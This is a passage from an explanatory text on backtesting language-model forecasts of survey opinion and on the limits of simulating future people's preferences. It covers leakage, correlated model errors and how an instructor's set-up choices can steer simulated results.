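We can't yet check a forecast of people's opinions in 2100, but we can check forecasts of opinions that surveys have already recorded. Americans in 2024, for example, were future people to a pollster in 1973, and we now have their answers. In a backtest, a researcher gives a forecaster survey results up to a past cutoff year, asks for a later result, and scores the forecast against the published figure. A backtest is supposed to withhold all information from after the cutoff, unlike the tests of anachronism, which ask a model about years its training text covers.

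### Scores and baselines

Suppose there are n questions, with fᵢ the forecast for question i and yᵢ the percentage that the later survey found. Two common scores are

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σᵢ |fᵢ − yᵢ|

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ).

A forecaster who is 5 points too high on one question and 5 points too low on another has a mean absolute error of 5 points and a bias of 0. The forecaster may also give a range for each answer, and interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside these ranges. About 90 per cent of results should fall inside the forecaster's 90 per cent intervals.

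These scores need a baseline, such as the naive forecast, which repeats the last known result. This forecast is hard to beat when opinion changes slowly, as it did in most of ChronoCulture's pairs of surveys.

Max Ghenis's *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026) describes a backtest of this kind. Ghenis chose 17 questions from the General Social Survey, on topics such as abortion, the death penalty and trust in other people, and tracked the percentage of respondents giving the answer he classed as liberal. He told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021, listed past percentages with their years, and asked for a single number for 2024. The baselines are the naive forecast, a straight line fitted to the past results, and two standard statistical methods for extending a series.

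### One question worked through

The share of respondents who said that sexual relations between adults of the same sex were not wrong at all rose from 42 per cent in 2010 to 62 per cent in 2021. The naive forecast for 2024, which assumes no change after 2021, is 62 per cent. A straight line through the two points rises by about 1.8 percentage points a year and reaches about 67 per cent in 2024.

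Ghenis's example prompt also includes figures for 1973 (11 per cent), 1990 (13), 2000 (29) and 2018 (57). A line fitted to all six figures is flatter, because opinion changed little between 1973 and 1990.

| Forecast for 2024 | Per cent | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six past results | 35.7 | −19.0 |
| Line fitted to all six | 60.6 | +5.9 |
| Naive forecast | 62.0 | +7.3 |
| Line through 2010 and 2021 | 67.5 | +12.8 |
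| GPT-4o | 69.0 | +14.3 |
| Published result | 54.7 | |

GPT-4o made a larger error than either line or the naive forecast. The result was 11 points below the bottom of its 90 per cent interval, which ran from 66 to 72. The line fitted to all six results came closest, but because it was already too low when opinion happened to fall. It puts 2021 at 57 per cent, five points under the real figure.

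### Whether opinion really turned back

The survey's method changed during these years. Interviewers questioned people face to face until 2020, used a mixture of methods in 2021, and then moved mostly to the web. People may admit disapproval more readily on a screen than to an interviewer, which could explain part of the fall since 2021. It cannot easily explain the fall from 61 per cent in 2022 to 55 in 2024, because both surveys were mostly online. (Ghenis's book chapter *Simulating Values* gives 72 per cent for 2022, which would make that fall 17 points instead of six, but his other tables have 61.)

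In a separate series, Gallup (2026) also found that the share of Americans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable fell, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, and it has stayed near that level. Support for legal same-sex marriage was 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and is now about 65 per cent (Fortune, 2026). So the reversal is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The measured level of acceptance also depends on the question. In another 2024 survey described by NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, about two-thirds of respondents had no problem with sexual relations between adults of the same sex.

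Ghenis suggests that success for a cause can mobilise its opponents. This fits Gallup's finding that most of the recent change was among Republicans. But in the General Social Survey, acceptance also fell by ten points among people aged 18 to 29 between 2021 and 2024. This counts against the expectation that opinion will become steadily more liberal as younger people replace older ones.

### Results for the other questions

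Across all 17 questions, *Simulating Values* reports a mean absolute error of 4.8 points for GPT-4o in 2024, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical average. The chapter's headline claim that language models did 2.2 times better than statistical baselines is based on the historical average, which is a weak baseline for opinions that have risen for decades. Compared with linear extrapolation, the models did 1.5 times better.

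The chapter's comparison leaves out the naive forecast, which repeats the 2021 result. For six of the questions, the survey's 2021 and 2024 figures are enough to calculate that forecast's error. It would have missed by 7 points on same-sex relations, 4 on abortion, 4 on the death penalty, 3 on gun permits, and 1 each on premarital sex and spending on racial issues, an average of 3.3. The naive forecast quite possibly beat GPT-4o, but this does not prove it, because these six questions may have been easier than the other eleven.

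Ghenis also tested forecasts over a longer period by giving an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, figures for 2010 and asking it to forecast those for 2024. The test covered 16 questions and left out the one on same-sex relations. The model's mean absolute error was 6.4 points, lower than the naive forecast's 9.2. Its bias was −4.4 points, mostly because it underestimated how far liberal answers would rise. For example, support for abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 per cent, but the model forecast 46.

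The model got the direction of change right on 14 of the 16 questions, but someone who guessed that every answer would become more liberal would have been right on 13. Ghenis had also picked questions on which opinion was known to have changed at some point, which put the naive forecast at a disadvantage.

GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow in the 2024 test, where its 80 per cent intervals contained only 59 per cent of the results. Ghenis widened the intervals by 21 per cent, which made their coverage about right. But he chose that amount to fit the same 2024 results, so only a later survey can show whether the correction works.

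*Simulating Values* also extends the forecasts to 2100. It gives an 80 per cent interval of 49 to 75 per cent for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030, and 69 to 91 per cent for 2100. Oddly, the range for 2100 is narrower, which implies that opinion 74 years ahead is easier to predict than opinion four years ahead. The chapter argues that long-run forecasts may be more reliable because generational replacement outlasts short-term swings, but a test over three years, or even fourteen, is too short to check this.

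### Filling gaps in old surveys

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) ran a much larger test, with 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They wanted to fill gaps in the survey, which asks most questions in only one or two years, often after an issue has become prominent. For example, it has no data on what Americans thought about same-sex marriage in the 1970s.

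Their system uses a language model, Alpaca-7B, to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers, not to role-play respondents. Each respondent and each survey year also has a list of numbers, and training adjusts these until the three lists together reproduce the known answers. The system then gives the probability that a given respondent would agree with a given statement in a given year. A weighted average of these probabilities estimates public opinion.

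Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the combinations of question and year, trained the system on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every combination.

| Position of the hidden year | Cases | Mean absolute error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before every year with known answers to the question | 1,401 | 4.6 |
| Between years with known answers | 6,051 | 3.4 |
| After every year with known answers | 1,406 | 4.9 |

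The last row differs from a real forecast because, when the system estimated people's answers to a question in a given year, it had already trained on their answers to other questions that year. Its accuracy depended mostly on those answers. Kim and Lee measured how often the system ranked a randomly chosen person who agreed above one who disagreed. The rate was 86 per cent. It fell to 72 per cent when they shuffled the respondents' numbers, but only to 85 per cent when they shuffled the years' numbers. The system is therefore good at inferring one opinion from another, but it has little basis for forecasting opinions in 2040, because nobody has answered that year's questions yet.

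Simple methods do well here too. A curve fitted to each question's own past results had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the system. The system did better when only two past results were available, or when the nearest one was at least three years away. It could also handle questions with only one past result, where no trend can be fitted, with an error of 5.1 points. Kim and Lee did not compare this with repeating the one known result.

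The system did much worse on questions it had not seen in any year, with only 17.5 per cent of its estimates coming within five points of the real figure. This matters for simulating future people because they will presumably argue about issues that no survey has asked about yet.

Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with polls by other organisations. The General Social Survey stopped asking about busing children to racially mixed schools after 1996, but their estimate for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll that year. Where the General Social Survey and another organisation asked matching questions in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 points on average. Software matched the questions, so some pairs may not have been equivalent. Even so, if a backtest switches from one survey to another partway through, a difference in method could easily look like a change in values.

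### When the model has already seen the answer

A backtest is unfair if the forecaster has already seen the result. This problem, called leakage, is hard to avoid with language models because their training text covers so much. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had training data up to September 2021, so when Ghenis gave it figures from 2010 and asked about 2024, its training text could have included survey reports from eleven of the fourteen years in between.

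The table compares the model's forecasts with survey results from 2018, which fall within the period its training data covered. The forecasts suggest that the model made little use of those results.

| Share giving the answer | 2010 | 2018 | Model's forecast for 2024 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion for any reason | 44% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 62% | 56% | 65% |
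| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 56% | 37% | 51% |
| Favour gun permits | 74% | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | 37% | 30% | 40% |

On these five questions, the model missed by an average of 9.8 points. If it had reproduced the 2018 figures, it would have missed by 4.6 points. Leakage therefore probably did not inflate these scores much, although it may have helped on other questions.

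GPT-4o's forecast for 2024 is a cleaner test, since the model's training data ended in October 2023. But the prompt gave the year as 2021, and by October 2023 the survey's 2022 results were public, showing acceptance of same-sex relations stalling at 61 per cent. GPT-4o may have been trained on those results, but its forecast did not reflect the stall.

Telling a model to ignore what came after a certain date does not reliably stop it from using later knowledge. Yakura and colleagues cite experiments in which prompting for an earlier knowledge cut-off often failed, especially when the later knowledge affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 1990 may avoid mentioning legal same-sex marriage but still treat wider acceptance of it as likely.

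The safest test uses only results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Such tests cover short periods, and each new model needs a new survey. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) announced the release of the 2024 data in June 2025, so training data running to mid-2026 may well include them. Researchers therefore cannot fairly repeat Ghenis's test on that survey with the best current models, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

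### Models trained only on old text

A time-bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In principle it allows a much longer backtest, because a model with a 1930 cutoff could be tested on almost a century of later opinion.

Talkie is a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of historical English text from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Its makers did not use modern AI software to read the scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts. TimeCapsule (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) is about a tenth of Talkie's size and was trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. With no modern definition of a computer to draw on, it described one as a "hypertrophied lung".

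One way to check a model's training cut-off is to test whether later text is harder for it to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* measures this in bits per byte, which is lower for more predictable text. Talkie scored 1.14 on text from before its cut-off and 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41 per cent. TimeCapsule's score rose by only 19 per cent, from 1.65 to 1.96. The smaller increase does not necessarily mean that more modern text leaked into TimeCapsule, since it was already much worse than Talkie at predicting text from before its own cut-off. A large increase does not rule out leakage either, because a few stray passages about votes for women would hardly change the average but could greatly affect a test of values.

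Even a model trained on no text from after its cutoff date learns from a biased sample of its period. More than a third of TimeCapsule's documents are parliamentary or legal, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model "should not be treated as a person sampled from a historical population". It extends the texts that literate people wrote and archives kept. Underwood and colleagues add that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them.

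The warning applies to the trial in which people predicted the moral judgements of Talkie or GPT-5.5. The two models gave opposing judgements on ten of the twelve questions, which included married women's paid work, spanking and interracial marriage. Before the trial, the Talkie group rated how much people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty at 5.49 out of seven on average, and afterwards at 4.66. The GPT-5.5 group's average fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. An inaccurate model could have had the same effect as Talkie. The trial also cannot show that Talkie's 1930 cut-off caused the change, because Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability too, and the Talkie group knew they were talking to a historical model.

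Yakura and colleagues made one small check of Talkie's accuracy. For the eight questions from old Gallup polls, they compared Talkie's usual answer with the majority answer in the oldest poll available. The two matched on five questions. Coin tosses would match on at least five about 36 per cent of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. Because the polls date from 1936 to 1969, the check is also the nearest thing to a test of whether a time-bounded model anticipates later views, although the researchers did not intend it as one. They used these polls because no earlier ones exist.

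Nobody appears to have published a proper test. Talkie is poorly suited to one, partly because there are no opinion polls from before its cut-off to use as a starting point. It also follows instructions badly. When the researchers told it to avoid circular reasoning, its answers repeated words from the instruction and were still circular, so asking it what percentage of people will approve of something in 1970 would probably produce nothing useful.

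Yakura and colleagues suggest building a series of models with cut-offs spread between 1900 and 2000. A model with a 1980 cut-off would be especially useful for forecasting. A researcher could give it the General Social Survey's results from the 1970s, ask it to predict the results of every later survey, and compare its predictions with the naive forecast over more than forty years.

*ProgressGym* covers far longer periods, but with weaker controls. It trained Llama 3 further on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, making one model per century. It then trained another model on preferences taken from these historical models, one century at a time, and scored how close its values came to those of later centuries. With one training method, following each century's preferences scored 31.7, and extending the latest change in a straight line scored 31.3. With another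 method, the scores were 23.3 for following, 27.2 for the straight line and 29.5 for a more elaborate extrapolation. The paper calls these results exploratory and reports that the historical models had limited ability to reflect how values had really changed. Llama 3 had also seen modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century texts, and the correct answers came from the historical models rather than from people.

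### Many questions but few trends

The sixteen forecasts are not independent tests. Four of Ghenis's questions are about whether the government spends too little on something, and a change in the political mood could shift the answers to all four. The 2010 survey was face to face and the 2024 survey was mostly online, so the change in method could have affected all sixteen results.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the average error is about as informative about bias as that of

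n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent questions. With 16 questions and a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, this comes to 16 / 5.5, or about three. Adding a hundred more questions from the same two surveys would raise it only to 3.3.

Testing forecasts on more periods and countries would help more. A forecaster who assumes that Americans will keep becoming more liberal will look skilful on most questions between 1990 and 2021, even if she doesn't understand why opinion moved. Years in which a trend reversed distinguish her from someone who does understand, but Ghenis's half-century series on same-sex relations has only one substantial fall.

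## Checking simulated preferences when the people do not exist

People who will be born in 2060 cannot tell an instructor today that a simulation of them is wrong. The instructor can still run indirect checks, but these are better at ruling a simulation out than at showing that it is right. In Tigre and Souto's procedure for simulated consumers, tests that use no human answers can lead a company to abandon a simulated panel, but never to trust it. To trust the panel, the company needs answers from real people, and even then the trust covers only one family of questions, one version of the model and the present. By that standard, an instructor could never trust a simulation of people who do not exist yet.

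### Tests on living people and past surveys

An obvious first step is to test the method on people who can answer. If a model wrongly predicts the preferences of today's tenants from a short persona, we have little reason to expect it to do better with the tenants of 2080, about whom it has less information. But the failure counts only against the kind of claim tested, since a method that cannot predict individuals may still estimate a population's average.

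Good results may depend on information that nobody has about future people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* registered predictions that GPT-4.1 made using 258 earlier answers from each of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area. When the researchers ranked the 22 new questions by average answer, the simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order. Two simple statistical methods reached only about 0.2. But the distributions of simulated and real answers differed detectably on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85 per cent of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16 per cent of real ones.

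The experiment tested the model on new questions but not on a new period, since the rankings for 2025 and 2026 were almost identical (0.98) on the 44 questions that the survey asked in both years. It is therefore good evidence that a model can answer unfamiliar questions for a familiar population. A simulation of people in 2080 also has to handle an unfamiliar population, without 258 earlier answers from each person.

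Backtests do include the passage of time. If a method cannot reproduce changes in opinion that have already happened, an instructor has little reason to rely on it for later ones. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the results or the test may cover years of steady change. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 per cent of the questions settled before its training cut-off and 44 per cent of those settled afterwards. Part of the drop may come from not knowing what led up to the later events, rather than from having no memorised answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of questions but ninth on those settled after every model's cut-off, so a contaminated backtest can lead an instructor to choose the wrong model.

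### Asking again in different words

An instructor can also reword the question, shuffle the options or change an irrelevant detail of the persona. If support for the sea wall falls from 70 to 40 per cent when the persona's name changes from Anna to Maya, the original figure was not based on anything known about 2080. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that a few set-up decisions changed simulated samples substantially. A set-up could match one feature of the human data well and fail completely on another.

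Some changes should affect the answer, such as whether the persona grew up behind the wall or inland, so the instructor has to decide before the test which details should matter.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer a questionnaire 20 times for the same 30 employees, and 23 of the models were at least as consistent as real people are when they retake such questionnaires. GPT-5.4 tied for the most consistent, but when the researchers compared six models at two levels of reasoning effort, its answers were the least like the real employees' at both levels. Repeating the questionnaire also misses some instability, since switching it from Lithuanian to English moved the average answers about five times as much as repeating it did. Training also makes many assistants give the same reply almost every time, so a stable answer may reflect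 that training more than any evidence about the person.

### When five models agree

Suppose five models all estimate that about two-thirds of residents in 2080 will want to raise the wall. This looks like five pieces of evidence, but the models have trained on much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. The formula for related survey questions also applies to related models. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of n models is

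σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent models it would be σ²/n. The correlated models therefore carry as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With five models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25.

Correlations close to 0.8 do occur. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 20 per cent chance will both be off by 80 percentage points if it happens, however independently they reasoned. But the three models also shared a tendency to overestimate how often the answer would be yes.

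Correlations are often lower when models judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared leading commercial models with downloadable open-weight models as judges of chatbot answers. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each correlation.

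| Task | Models or set-ups | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Judging sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Checking product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Judging answers, leading models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 6 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Judging answers, one leading and one open-weight model (same source) | 2 | 0.07 | 1.9 |

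By this measure, two dissimilar judges counted for about as much as six similar ones, although independence does not make a weak judge accurate. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on about 91 per cent of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong on the same item.

Choosing the best model from each company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for the best single model.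 However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models in its test, although a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another.

An instructor cannot measure r for the residents of 2080, because calculating a model's error requires knowing their actual preferences. Simulations of living people suggest r could be high. All four models tested by Chen and colleagues exaggerated how strongly people's politics shape their other opinions, so agreement among the models would have made a stereotype look accurate. This weakens Tigre and Souto's argument that a pattern shared by differently trained models probably reflects the real population. Their advice to abandon a panel when models rank groups very differently is sounder, because if one model puts support for the wall at 20 per cent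 and another at 80, at least one is badly wrong.

The formula is also too optimistic because it covers only errors that vary from question to question. Suppose every model simulates people in 2080 with today's values and so misses a 20-point shift in opinion. The average of a thousand models would still be off by 20 points, even if their other errors were independent.

### Asking experts and young people

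Engineers can reject a simulated resident who describes a wall that could not stand, and demographers can reject a town with an impossible number of children. Young people can object when a character meant to be from their generation repeats what adults say about it. Some of them also belong to the population being simulated, since someone who is 16 in 2026 will be 70 in 2080. These objections are useful because reviewers can explain them and the instructor can often check them.

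Approval is much weaker evidence. A teenager can report what she wants now, but neither she nor the model has experienced being 70. Experts and models may also share present-day assumptions. Historians found it hard to judge whether simulated answers were plausible even for 1914, a period they had studied.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of social simulations, found 14 papers that relied on judgements by experts, paid online workers or language models. In the worst cases, researchers asked a model whether its own output was believable. Reviewers who read transcripts may react mostly to style, so a fluent character could pass even if its opinions were wrong.

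### Sealing a prediction until the cohort grows up

The most direct test is to record a prediction now and ask the people later. A child born in the coastal town in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045. Before she is born, researchers could record a prediction of how her age group will answer 30 survey questions in 2045, alongside a naive forecast that opinion will stay the same.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends timestamping the model's weights, the prompts, the input data and the forecasts before the outcomes exist, then scoring the forecasts by rules set in advance. If researchers also publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, they can later show that nobody has altered the file, because any edit would change the hash. The hash does not reveal the forecast, so the forecast cannot influence the children's opinions. *Message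 capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used hashes this way for predictions about an experiment, but notes that its records were kept locally, not in an independent registry. An outside archive would matter more over 18 years, because the original team may have dispersed by then.

The archive should hold the answers as well as the instructions for producing them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė lost some data within a single project because providers had retired models or limited access to them. The later survey may also lack some of the data the test needs. The Baltimore researchers registered five comparisons between groups but could calculate only four once the answers came in.

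If the forecast does worse than the naive one in 2045, that will be strong evidence against the method for this cohort and these questions. A good score would be encouraging, but one political trend may have moved all the answers. The cohort will also have lived under only one of the policies the council considered, so the forecasts for the others will remain untested. The result will come 15 years after the council's 2030 decision, so sealed predictions mainly help later instructors. Those instructors could start learning sooner if researchers also scored shorter forecasts every few years.

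### From ten years to eighty

A method that passed every available test might still fail under different conditions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites an argument that the field's most fundamental barrier is simulating people in settings poorly represented in the training data.

An error too small to notice over ten years can become large over eighty. Suppose a model underestimates the growth in support for relocation by 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years its estimate is 3 points too low, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 1,000 people. After eighty years it is 24 points too low. Researchers also have few long periods to test, because regular polling began in the 1930s and has covered nine separate ten-year periods but only one of eighty years.

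Preferences are harder to predict when a policy changes what people want. Past surveys record opinion under the policies that governments adopted, and perhaps no town like this one has ever moved inland. Learning how opinion usually drifts is not enough to predict how relocation would change it. Models struggle even with a much smaller intervention. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes simulations of real participants in a public deliberation. The simulated discussions were well reasoned, but the simulated participants' opinions did not change as those of the real participants had.

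### Why climate projections are a partial precedent

Nobody has observed the climate or population of 2100 either, yet governments use projections of both. It would be unreasonable to reject every forecast that goes beyond its data. Climate and population models extrapolate using mechanisms that researchers can study separately. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and a country's population next year must equal this year's population plus births and net migration, minus deaths. Researchers also specify the scenarios behind their projections, so a climate projection describes what would follow from a given path of emissions, not whether the world will take that path.

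Forecasts of opinion can also use scenarios, and one mechanism they can model is the gradual replacement of older people by younger ones. Everyone who will be over 54 in 2080 is already alive, and demographers can estimate how many of them will survive until then. Researchers can therefore calculate how this replacement would change public opinion if each generation kept its present views.

The comparison fails for preferences that people have yet to form, because today's decisions can shape them. Building a wall does not change how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but children who grow up behind the wall may come to value it. The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to economic models in the 1970s, arguing that relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another. Population projections are also weakest where they depend on future choices. Before the Second World War,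 for example, demographers generally failed to foresee the baby boom.

A language model may reproduce past opinion without containing anything like the process that formed it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns against confusing the ability to generate a pattern with a plausible mechanism for it. It also cites evidence that language models do worse on periods missing from their training data, as any future year such as 2080 must be.

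Agreement among models can mislead people in established fields too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining 28 models of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States improved accuracy by 34 per cent, far less than 28 independent and unbiased models would have achieved.

### Reporting a range of answers, or none

An honest report on the residents of 2080 would give a range for each scenario, list its assumptions and say "unknown" where there is no basis for an estimate. The instructor has to require "unknown" answers because models tend not to give them. In the Baltimore experiment, GPT-4.1 predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 per cent. Tigre and Souto's procedure for adjusting simulated answers has a similar rule. It returns "correction unavailable" instead of a number if the necessary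 human data are missing.

A short report to the coastal town's council might look like this. The figures and the evidence are invented.

**Question:** What share of adult residents in 2080 would rather defend the old site than live inland?

| Scenario | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wall built, no serious flood | 60–95% | Surveys in towns with old sea walls |
| Wall built, one fatal flood | 25–80% | Three flooded towns with very different results |
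| Town moved inland in the 2030s | 5–40% | Surveys in relocated villages, none moved more than 40 years ago |
| Wall built, most residents replaced by newcomers | Unknown | No evidence about who would come or why |

The scenarios assume that the sea rises by 40 to 80 centimetres and that residents can afford to live at either site. All but the last also assume that most adults in 2080 grew up in the town.

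Five models gave similar answers, which the council should count as one or two sources. The method has passed a ten-year backtest, but not one covering a longer period. Nobody has tested it on a relocated town.

**Not estimated:** The probability of each scenario, and how much safety residents would give up to stay.

Before seeing any results, the council should decide when an estimate counts as "unknown", for instance when there is no real community to compare it with. Otherwise it could keep the estimates it likes and dismiss the rest as uncertain. It should also base the width of each range on the method's past errors rather than the model's stated confidence, since GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow when Ghenis tested them. Averaging the rows into one figure would again hide an assumption about which policy the town adopts.

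A report like this does not settle a council's choice between the wall and relocation, because the answer depends mostly on which policy the residents grow up with. The format is more useful when most residents want the same thing in every scenario. If at least 80 per cent in each wanted the council to publish the wall's inspection reports, the council would not need to know which future to expect. It would still have to check whether the models agreed only because people today want those reports published.

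*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) calls for reports on how developers build simulations and how governments use them, which the specimen partly provides. The paper also argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. People born in 2060 cannot take part in a decision made in 2030, so a strict reading of this condition would rule out the simulation however well the council reported its uncertainty.

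## How the instructor's own preferences enter the simulated voice

The specimen report to the coastal town's council gave a range for each scenario, but someone had to write the scenarios, describe the residents of 2080 and word the question. If the council's planners already want to raise the wall, each of these tasks gives them a chance to produce a simulated majority for it. They can do this deliberately, but their preferences can also affect the result through a series of choices they make in good faith.

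### Choices that each look reasonable

The instructor's preferences enter most obviously through the persona. A biography that placed the speaker "behind the old sea wall" was enough to decide the majority in an earlier example, and subtler details, such as a job in the harbour or a memory of a flood, could also change the answer.

If the model retrieves documents, the instructor also chooses which documents it can retrieve. Engineers have probably written a great deal about the town's wall, while nobody has written much about a new town that hasn't been built. Even planners who honestly included everything they could find would give the model more material about the wall. People who read the simulated answer will rarely read those documents.

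The wording and layout of the question also affect the answer. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) also lists the phrasing of the prompt and the format of the reply as influences, and concludes that a simulated answer has to be interpreted together with the set-up that produced it.

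Finally, the instructor picks the model. When models acted as trustees for imaginary voters, their votes moved towards the models' default positions. An instructor who knows those defaults can therefore choose a model whose defaults match her views, and one who doesn't know them may prefer the model whose answers seem most sensible to her.

These effects can add up. In the invented example below, support for the wall averages 50 per cent, and each choice moves it up or down by a fixed amount.

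| Choice | Option that raises support | Option that lowers it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Grew up in the town | Moved there at forty | 16 |
| Question | Should the town protect its homes with a higher wall? | Should the town spend more money on its wall? | 10 |
| Model | Model A | Model B | 8 |

The eight possible set-ups give 33, 41, 43, 49, 51, 57, 59 and 67 per cent. Each of the six options is defensible, but the combination chosen can move the result from a two-to-one loss for the wall to a two-to-one win.

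### Choosing which run to report

An instructor can also try several set-ups and report only one. Suppose the planners try ten defensible set-ups, and each has a 30 per cent chance of producing a majority for the wall. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97.

Real set-ups are rarely independent, because many of them share a model or a persona. Suppose that with probability c all ten give the same verdict, and that otherwise they vary independently. The correlation between any two verdicts is then also c, and the chance of at least one majority for the wall is

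0.3c + 0.97(1 − c).

This is 64 per cent when c is 0.5 and 43 per cent when c is 0.8. Correlation reduces the planners' room for choice, but some remains unless all ten set-ups always agree.

Planners who would never hide nine results out of ten can still select favourable results by accident. If a simulated majority opposes the wall, they are surprised, so they check the prompt, find something to improve and run it again, but they see no reason to check if a majority supports it. If each run independently has a 30 per cent chance of a favourable result, one such retry raises the chance of getting one to 51 per cent, and a second raises it to 66. Even if each correction improves the prompt, looking for mistakes only after unwelcome answers biases the result.

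A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell this drift from deliberate steering. Steering is sometimes acceptable. Fulay and Roy instructed some of their simulated stakeholders to be sceptical, but they published that instruction and were not trying to measure opinion.

### How far defensible set-ups differ

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible methods. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins of the University of Bern measured how much of it a simulation offers. He took 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards black and white Americans. He then simulated the same people in 252 ways by combining nine models, three amounts of demographic detail, three ways of presenting the questions and different settings for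 how long the models reasoned. For models without a reasoning setting, he varied the temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is.

Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so an instructor could have reported a strong link, no link or a reversed one. Changing only the temperature of one model gave correlations of 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Randomness within each set-up is unlikely to explain the whole range, because the range was just as wide among set-ups with a temperature of 0, where repeated runs differ least.

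The human figure was also uncertain. When Cummins split the 85 people at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations typically missed the human figure by 0.26, so an average set-up did about as well as a survey of 42 people. But an instructor can choose a simulation's error by choosing the set-up, and simulating more people doesn't remove that error the way surveying more people reduces random sampling error.

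His second experiment used the study by Argyle and colleagues that made silicon sampling well known. They had checked whether simulated voters reproduced the links between eleven survey items, such as church attendance and party. The original simulation scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means the simulated links follow the human pattern perfectly. Cummins tried 66 alternatives with 500 of the same survey's respondents. Thirteen alternatives did not produce enough usable answers, and the other 53 scored between 0.23 and 0.84.

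Always using the set-up that did best does not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo with detailed profiles and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second experiment but ranked in the bottom third in the first. Newer models did no better than older ones, although the newest that Cummins tested, GPT-5-mini, is well behind the best of late 2026. Cummins was not working for a sponsor, so his results show how much room there is for steering but don't measure how often people do it.

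### Prompting a preference for the present or the future

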